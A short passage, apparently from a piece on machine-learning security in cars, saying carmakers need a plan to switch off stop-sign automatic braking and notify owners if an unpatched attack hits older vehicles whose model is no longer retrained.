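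The carmaker also needs a plan for old cars, which may stay in use long after the supplier has stopped retraining their model. If a serious attack appears then and no repair is available, it should be able to switch off automatic braking for stop signs and tell the owners.
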